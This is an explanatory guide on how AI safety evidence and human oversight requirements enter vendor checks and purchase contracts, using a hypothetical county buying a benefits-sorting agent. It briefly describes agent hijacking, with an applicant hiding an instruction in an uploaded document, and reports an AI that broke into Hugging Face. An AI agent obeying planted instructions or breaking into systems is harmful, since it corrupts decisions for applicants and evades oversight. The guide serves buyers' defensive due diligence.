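# How AI safety testing and oversight requirements reach vendor checks and purchase contracts

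## How a safety commitment becomes a condition of purchase

AI procurement means choosing, buying and managing an AI system made by another organisation. Buyers have long asked software sellers about price, reliability and data security. With AI, they increasingly ask for safety evidence too, meaning documents or results that show how a system was tested, what controls it has and how people oversee it. A buyer can ask for this evidence during due diligence, the checks it makes before signing, and can also write the demand into the contract so that the seller has to keep meeting it. These demands come from statutes, government purchasing policy, industry agreements or companies' public promises, and many never reach a contract.

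### Who stands in the chain

A hypothetical county wants to buy an AI agent to sort the 10,000 benefit applications it receives each month. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The vendor built this one on another company's language model. The agent reads each application and sends it to a queue for routine processing, for missing documents or for closer review by a caseworker.

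The developer is the company that trained the model, the vendor is the company that sells the finished product, and the deployer is the county, which uses it. In other purchases, the developer sells directly and is also the vendor. Subcontractors, such as a cloud host or a firm that runs the support desk, work under the vendor. The applicants have signed no contract, but they are harmed when the agent puts a sound application in the wrong queue.

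Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, point out that an organisation may take on the legal duties of a "provider" under the EU's AI Act if it puts its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose. These are roughly the duties of the system's maker, and a buyer that relabels a purchased chatbot as its own may take them on.

Each buyer further along the supply chain gets less information about the model. The developer knows which tests it ran, including the ones that went badly. The vendor knows what the developer chose to pass on, plus whatever it found in its own testing. The county sees a demonstration and sales documents. Okoro and Radeljić note that intellectual-property restrictions, security concerns and limited contractual rights can all keep a customer from getting complete information, even when it presses for more. Private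 firms have the same problem. Okoro and Radeljić cite a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which about a third of AI uses involved an outside supplier.

Many buyers also do not know what to ask. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These shares are a crude measure, since one good clause can do more than ten weak ones, but they fit the paper's account of agencies that check cost and vendor qualifications and may never ask about bias testing. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so a question missed at the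 start can go unanswered for years. Kim and Kesari propose that states require a fact sheet from every AI vendor as a condition of award and renewal. The county could adopt this requirement without waiting for its state.

### Four routes into a contract

A safety expectation can reach a contract when a law binds the buyer or the vendor, a large buyer sets terms that others copy, a certificate or insurance policy becomes customary, or somebody writes a voluntary promise into the contract. Laws and large buyers already shape what vendors have to sign. For AI, customary certificates and enforceable promises are still mostly predictions.

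Legal requirements often affect companies that the law may not cover directly. For example, a European lender might rely on credit scores from a firm in Lagos. Credit scoring may count as a high-risk use, which carries stricter duties under the AI Act, and the lender cannot show how the system was tested unless the Lagos firm tells it. So the lender sends the firm a questionnaire, then adds warranties, audit rights and a duty to report incidents to the contract. Okoro and Radeljić call this contractual exposure, and they stress that such a clause does not by itself place the supplier under every duty in the Act. They studied legal texts, policy documents and scenarios but did not count contracts, so they explain the mechanism better than they establish how common it is.

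Their August 2026 start date for the Act's high-risk duties is out of date, because the EU has postponed those duties. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the new start date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A European buyer that signs a three-year contract today will still be in it when those duties begin, so it has reason to ask for the evidence now.

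Large buyers spread terms most visibly through cooperative purchasing. One US state runs the competition and negotiates the contract, and other states and local governments buy under it without repeating the process. This saves work, but it spreads bad terms as well as good ones, and Kim and Kesari warn that it can lock many jurisdictions into the same conditions. If the county buys its agent this way, the state that negotiated the contract will already have settled most of the safety terms.

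Looser copying of AI clauses is often recommended, but examples are harder to find. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* points public buyers to model AI clauses from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private companies to borrow the structure of the AI clause that the US government's central purchasing agency brought into force in October 2026, but not to assume they have that agency's bargaining power. Neither source shows that private buyers have started to copy these clauses.

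The closest example of a certificate on its way to becoming a purchasing condition is the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for internet-connected consumer products. In June 2025 President Trump told the officials who write federal purchasing rules to take steps towards requiring the label on such products when vendors sell them to the government. The order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), set a target of 4 January 2027. AI buyers could likewise prefer certified vendors at first and later refuse to consider any others. With insurance, the insurer would ask for safety evidence before covering the vendor, and the buyer would ask only for proof of cover. It is uncertain whether either practice will become routine for AI.

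A voluntary promise starts with much less force. A developer may publicly promise, perhaps in a voluntary accord such as the White House one, to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. If it skips a test, the county ordinarily has no claim, because the developer promised the county nothing. The county can have a claim against its vendor if their contract repeats the promise as a warranty and attaches a remedy, such as a refund or a right to terminate. But the vendor can safely warrant only what the developer will confirm, so the same term has to appear in the contract between vendor and developer. Lawyers call this a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. A small vendor may have little chance of imposing any term on a large developer.

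### A precedent from ordinary software

The United States has already tried to make one safety expectation, the security of ordinary software, a condition of purchase across its whole government. The attempt lasted under five years.

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on 12 May 2021, used federal purchasing to enforce guidance on software security. Section 4 directed NIST, the US standards agency, to issue guidance on developing software securely (Federal Register, 2021). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, had to make agencies follow the guidance for software they bought after the order. Within a year, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend contract language requiring suppliers to comply and to attest that they did. Once that language became a final rule, agencies were to remove noncompliant products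 from the government's main purchasing contracts.

OMB carried out its part on 14 September 2022 by issuing memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. Before using a covered product, an agency had to obtain an attestation, which was the producer's own statement that it followed the secure practices. Nobody outside the company had to check that statement. The rule covered operating systems, applications and cloud services. A producer could instead offer assurance, meaning an opinion from an approved outside assessor who had checked its practices, and an agency could require this for critical products. A producer that could not attest to a practice had to identify it, explain how it was limiting the risk in the meantime and submit a plan for fixing the problem. These duties all fell on the agencies, but they affected vendors because an agency was not supposed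 to use a product without the paperwork.

Agencies had 270 days, until 11 June 2023, to collect attestations for critical software. Two days before that deadline, OMB issued memorandum M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), which delayed collection by tying the deadlines to a standard form that had not been finalized. The memorandum required agencies to collect attestations only from the maker of the end product, not from the makers of its components. OMB reasoned that the end producer was best placed to ensure the product's security. Under that rule, the county would hold a statement from the vendor but nothing from the model's developer, although the model is the part that the vendor understands least. OMB also exempted free, publicly available software, on the ground that its users have no chance to negotiate.

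OMB and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) on 11 March 2024. The law firm Wiley, in *What Does CISA’s Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*, gave the new deadlines as 8 June 2024 for critical software and 8 September for the rest. The requirement then spread through federal purchasing. The Department of Commerce (2024) set up its own procedure for collecting attestations. NASA SEWP, a government-wide purchasing programme, advised buyers to search a central repository in case the producer had already filed. Because one signed form could serve every agency, repeating the demand took little extra work.

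The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a small agency that insures private pensions, found it easier to collect the forms than to make sense of them. *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, examined 26 attestations and found that 16 did not follow the form's instructions. The agency was still missing attestations for 22 critical products. Two producers admitted that they could not vouch for every practice, and one of them did not supply the plan that OMB demanded, but the agency kept using both products. Staff could not reliably match the forms to their own software inventory, and one official told the auditors that "the numbers don't always make sense." Officials also said that an agency of their size lacked the leverage to make vendors complete the form properly.

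Biden tried to add checking in his last week in office, when he signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), on 16 January. In it he complained that some vendors committed to secure practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. He again sought contract language, this time requiring machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would check a sample of the attestations against that evidence. The government would publish the results by vendor name and could refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

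Trump deleted those provisions on 6 June 2025, in the same order that promoted the Cyber Trust Mark. As Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* noted, he left the 2021 order and both OMB memoranda in place, so agencies still had to collect forms, but there was no longer a plan for checking them.

OMB ended the mandate on 23 January 2026, when its director, Russell Vought, rescinded both earlier memoranda by issuing M-26-05. In that document, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, he called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements that suited them, and ignored insecure hardware.

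The industry group SAFECode disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote that a vendor with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirement already and had only to state that it did. His main complaint was that the form covered only a subset of NIST's practices. He also valued having a single form because it gave vendors one consistent message and gave agencies a baseline without using scarce expertise to write their own.

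The pension agency's audit partly supports both sides. If vendors can file 16 of 26 forms incorrectly and still keep the agency as a customer, the forms are weak evidence that their software is secure, and Vought's charge of empty compliance has some force. But the agency could not get proper answers even with a government-wide mandate behind it, so there is little reason to expect it to do better with its own questionnaire. The audit covers only one agency, and neither Vought nor Lipner offered a measurement of whether vendors' software had become safer.

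Agencies can still use much of the old system. They must keep inventories of their software and hardware, and they may keep using the form or write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) warned vendors against treating the change as permission to neglect security, and Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) told them to watch for each agency's own requirements. Rescinding a policy also does not by itself change a signed contract. An agency that had put the duty to attest into its contracts could still enforce it after January 2026, while one that had relied on the mandate alone had to request attestations again.

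## Finding out what evidence a vendor should already have

A county buying one AI agent has even less leverage than the pension agency had. Its best chance of getting evidence is to ask for documents that the model's developer already has to produce for someone else. Several programmes create such documents, and a buyer that knows who receives each one can tell whether a vendor is withholding a public report or has nothing to hand over.

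Nearly all of these programmes cover frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and extreme dangers such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The county can learn from them how carefully the company behind its agent's model handles risk, but almost nothing about how often the agent puts a sound application in the wrong queue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump said that day that it would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google,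 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later accounts replace xAI with SpaceX, which owns it. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although both sell AI models to businesses and governments. If the county's vendor built its agent on a model from a company outside the six, the county has no evidence to request under the accord.

The accord has four points:

1. Each company adopts "robust internal controls", including controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends.
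2. Internal staff deal with the risks they find, and have enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems.
3. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response.

Accounts differ on what the board committee will read. Duball describes internal progress reports on the company's controls. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said boards would independently review the auditors' reports. The difference matters because a board that sees only management's summary may never learn what the auditor objected to.

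The September text set no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

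These deadlines require less than they may seem to. A company meets the auditor deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. In February 2027, a vendor could truthfully tell the county that the developer has an auditor but no audit report. The minimum standards are internal, so each company writes its own. The board meeting is only a goal. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce, so it is the only document the county can expect to find without asking.

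None of the December commitments requires a signatory to show its customers an audit report. Zuckerberg said the basic idea was to give the public "and our customers confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", but he described the auditor reporting only to the board. A developer may still share a report, perhaps in summary or under a confidentiality agreement. The county's vendor is better placed than the county to ask for one, because the vendor pays the developer.

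### Government testing before release

The US government also tests some models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. These gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release.

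Customers see the results only when the centre or the developer decides to publish them. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released reports on their joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Developers sometimes describe government testing in a system card, their published report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. A buyer can look for these reports and system cards but cannot demand them.

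The centre has published more of its findings on models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the American models tested. The models have changed since then, but few government tests come closer to the county's own problem, which is that an applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document telling the agent to send the application straight to routine processing.

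President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), set up a separate, much more secretive arrangement. The order does not name CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and they consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

Under the order, those agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release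 the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The government may share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but customers are not listed, and the access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order also states that it authorizes no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. If a salesperson tells the county that the government has tested or cleared a model under this order, that means at most that the developer volunteered and officials looked at the model's cyber capabilities. The order gives officials no power to approve a model for sale.

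The order also directs CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The county might get a strong model this way to help defend its network, but it would still have no test report on the model inside its benefits agent.

### What developers have to publish

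State law gives buyers more evidence than either federal arrangement, because it requires developers to publish documents on their websites. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only a small number of companies can afford. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates.

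A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it secures its unreleased models, and how it uses third parties to check its work. It must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control.

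When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report. Every report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Many developers put this material in the system card.

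For the county, the useful part of the report is the developer's terms. If they restrict automated decisions about public benefits, or require human review of those decisions, the vendor may be selling a product it has no right to sell. The disclosure about outside evaluators could also make some of the accord's auditing public, because a signatory that involves its new auditor in the risk assessments for its next model would have to say so in that model's report.

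The California law applies to developers, and only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A published framework is therefore somewhat better evidence than a sales presentation, for which the developer faces no such penalty. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

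The county cannot get every report the law requires. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to it, usually within 15 days. Those filings are exempt from California's public records law, so a customer that wants to hear about incidents has to make notification a requirement in its contract.

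New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to follow California's law closely. It too requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a buyer signing in December 2026 can rely only on California's law. Either law could change. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

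Another document that buyers tend to overlook is the prospectus a company publishes when it sells shares to the public. It has to warn investors about material risks, and securities law punishes false statements in it. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and that with autonomous capabilities, "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences." Lawyers write such warnings to cover every possibility, so the warnings do not measure how likely the harm is. But they are useful when a vendor claims that an agent built on the company's model carries no such risk.

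### What the EU makes developers tell the firms that build on their models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act does the most to move information about a model down the supply chain. It applies to "providers" of general-purpose models (roughly, their developers). Since 2 August 2025 they have had to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not postpone this one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

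The right belongs to the firm that builds the product. In Ireland, a city's vendor could require the documentation from the developer, but the city could only ask the vendor to pass it on, and the vendor might have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids this. An American county is in an even weaker position, since the Act protects the EU market. But a developer that has written the document for European firms can send a copy to an American vendor with almost no effort, so the county loses nothing by having its vendor ask.

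The contents may disappoint a buyer looking for test results. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the architecture and the number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build the model into a product
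- the type and origin of the training data, where applicable

A different annex, Annex XI, covers test results. It requires developers of the most powerful models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", to document their evaluation results and their adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, while a firm building on the model gets the specification.

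A vendor can push for more than the Annex XII list. Article 53 also requires the information to give the firm building on the model a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable that firm to meet its own legal duties. If the Irish city's vendor needs to know how well the model reads scanned forms in Irish before it can sell a compliant product, it can argue that Article 53 requires the developer to provide that information, although the developer may invoke the Act's protection for trade secrets.

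The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes such requests more practical. Developers can voluntarily follow its measures to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form that marks which entries are for building firms and which are for authorities. They also publish a contact point for requests and promise to answer a building firm's justified request for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. When the Code opened for signature, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still binds both companies, but a vendor building on their models cannot hold them to the 14-day deadline.

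Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of systemic-risk models send the AI Office a full report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A buyer should look for the summary, but its absence does not show that the developer did no testing.

The documentation duty has one large exception. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, with its parameters and basic technical information public, does not have to give separate documentation to firms that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. Small vendors often build on such models because they are cheap, and then have to rely on what the developer posted and on their own tests.

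The Act will require makers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use that cover accuracy and known risks. This duty, one of those postponed to December 2027, will apply to systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits.

### What industry coalitions produce

Vendors also cite membership of industry safety groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. It publishes technical reports, which customers can read, on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its members have also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats they discover, but customers do not receive these warnings.

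The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS, includes cloud and security companies. It publishes free guidance on securing AI systems, including the software and data that go into them. A buyer without its own specialists can use the guidance to work out what a competent vendor should be doing.

Neither group's guidance is evidence about a particular product. A company can join one of these groups, contribute to a paper on secure agents, and still sell an insecure one. If the county's vendor mentions its membership, the county should ask which of the group's recommendations the vendor follows for this agent and which document shows this. The GovAI Coalition works on behalf of buyers.

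### Whether the accord gives buyers a usable baseline

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Zuckerberg presented it as a start that the whole industry could agree on.

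The list is useful to a buyer mainly because six large developers have accepted it. For any of them, the county can ask who the external auditor is and which models and controls the audit will cover, then compare the answers. A developer that has no auditor after 31 December has missed a public deadline.

The accord also goes further than California law in one respect. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire an auditor. At the federal level, the realistic alternative to the accord was probably no rule at all. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains at an impasse.

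The accord's second point also addresses a real failure. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal team with real authority, and a board committee that heard from it, might have got OpenAI to act on those concerns. Each company will decide whether its new team has that authority.

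The critics' first complaint is that the terms are undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not establish who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore meet the commitment by letting an expert firm examine everything, and another by hiring a friendly firm to look at two controls. Customers might then mistake the narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter definitions would bring it business. But the December deadlines support the complaint, because they call for "an external auditor" and set no qualifications.

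The critics also complain that nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When asked about models that cause harm, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims and would naturally act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

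The critics have the stronger argument on whether a signature shows that a model is safe. The accord has less force behind it than the software attestation mandate, and even under that mandate most of the forms the pension agency received were faulty. The accord's supporters are right that it helps a buyer decide what to ask for. The county should therefore give the vendor full credit for any document the developer produces because it signed, but none for the signature itself.

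The table sets out what each programme produces and how a buyer could get hold of it.

| Programme | Evidence produced | Availability to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Controls roadmap, internal standards, outside audit, board review | Roadmap to be announced; no duty to show customers the rest |
| CAISI testing (voluntary) | Government test results before and after release | Only what CAISI or the developer publishes |
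| Order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary for developers) | Classified assessment of cyber capabilities | None; the government may share with developers and researchers |
| California SB 53 (binding) | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports | Framework and transparency report are public, with redactions; incident reports are not |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from 1 January 2027) | Safety framework, incident reports | Framework is public; incident reports go to the state |
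| Securities law (binding on companies selling shares to the public) | Prospectus with risk warnings | Public |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (binding) | Technical documentation for firms building on the model | Through the vendor, if confidentiality terms allow |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Standard documentation form, risk report on the most powerful models | Form through the vendor; a summary of the risk report may be public |
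| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary) | Technical reports, warnings shared among members | Reports are public; warnings are not |
| Coalition for Secure AI (voluntary) | Security guidance | Public, but says nothing about a particular product |

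## Deciding how much evidence and human oversight the use requires

The documents in that table describe models and the companies that train them. The same model can power a tool that tidies meeting notes and one that delays somebody's rent support, so a buyer has to decide what the system will be allowed to do before deciding how much evidence is enough. US federal policy and the EU's AI Act both classify AI by use and set stricter requirements for uses that affect people's rights or safety.

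### Sorting a purchase by what the system decides

The county can start by asking what happens to a person if the output is wrong, and whether anyone redoes the work before acting on it. It should also ask how many people a mistake would reach and whether staff would notice in time to correct it. Based on the answers, the county might sort uses into three classes.

| What the system does | Example | What the county needs before use |
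|---|---|---|
| Helps staff with work they check anyway | Drafting minutes of an internal meeting | Security and privacy checks, rules for staff |
| Gives the public information they may act on | A chatbot that answers questions about benefits | The same, plus accuracy tests on local questions and a way to reach a person |
| Settles, or largely settles, what happens to someone | The agent that sorts benefit applications | The same, plus tests on the county's own cases, an impact assessment, trained reviewers who can stop the system, monitoring and appeals |

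In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari recommend that states review purchases in risk tiers of this kind, and they point to San José and Colorado as models. The buyer has to assign the tier itself because a vendor has an obvious interest in calling its product an assistant. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues also found, in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), that the fact sheets vendors fill in fall short as stand-alone risk assessments.

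### The US federal minimum for high-impact uses

The federal government's version of the top class is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB issued as memorandum M-25-21. It binds only federal agencies, but a county can copy it. A use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use meet this test when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. One covers applying for critical federal benefits, deciding those applications and looking for fraud. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing.

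For each high-impact use, the agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. An agency that cannot see the model, code or data must test by other means, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.
2. Write an impact assessment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
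3. Monitor the system in use, looking for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
4. Train the operators periodically, on this particular system, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency can extend an appeals process it already has.
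7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

The fifth is the vaguest. An agency could read it as requiring one reviewer for every case or one for every thousand, and the memorandum does not require the agency to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Two other memoranda, M-25-22 and M-26-04, cover how agencies buy AI.

Only the Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must find in writing that, for the particular system, following the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law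 Review. A county that adopts the list of practices should also adopt this waiver rule, because otherwise the manager who wants the system will decide whether it needs testing.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible and apply the seven practices where practicable. The county should read "limited" strictly, because a three-month trial of its agent on live applications would sort 30,000 of them.

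Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and reported that waivers were rare. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the agency's own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update.

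Some agencies relabelled AI systems so that they no longer counted as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy with two Microsoft Copilot tools. The new labels may well be right, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision. But relabelling also takes much less work than complying with the high-impact requirements, and an outsider cannot tell from the inventory whether an agency was correcting a label or avoiding that work.

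The same difficulty shows up across the government. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classed 12% of them, or roughly 430, as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency decided are not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, said many agencies had argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would cover many minor tools and leave reviewers less time for each use.

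The county's vendor could make the agencies' argument that the agent only picks a queue and a caseworker decides whether to grant the benefit. But M-25-21 does not excuse an agency from its requirements merely because a person is involved, and a family whose sound application sits for weeks in the missing-documents queue loses something material even if no one formally refuses it. The county can also check how often caseworkers move applications to a different queue. If they change only a handful of the agent's 10,000 monthly choices, the agent is in practice deciding where applications go, and the county should put it in the top class.

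### What the EU will require for high-risk uses

The EU divides the work between the provider, which is usually the vendor, and the deployer. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A benefits office should look for this figure early.

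Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A buyer cannot make up for a missing control by training its staff. For example, if the agent sends an applicant a letter as soon as it chooses a queue, a caseworker who disagrees an hour later cannot stop the letter.

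The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises deployers' duties under that article. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, manage the data they put into it, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also register their use of the system and, under Article 27, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

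None of these duties applied in December 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as deciding eligibility for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change. An Irish city that buys a benefits agent now might therefore have more than three years to comply, but it would be unwise to plan on that, because a significant redesign by the vendor after December 2027 would end the grace period.

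A much weaker duty already applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level of it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) interprets this as a duty to document training rather than to certify anyone's competence.

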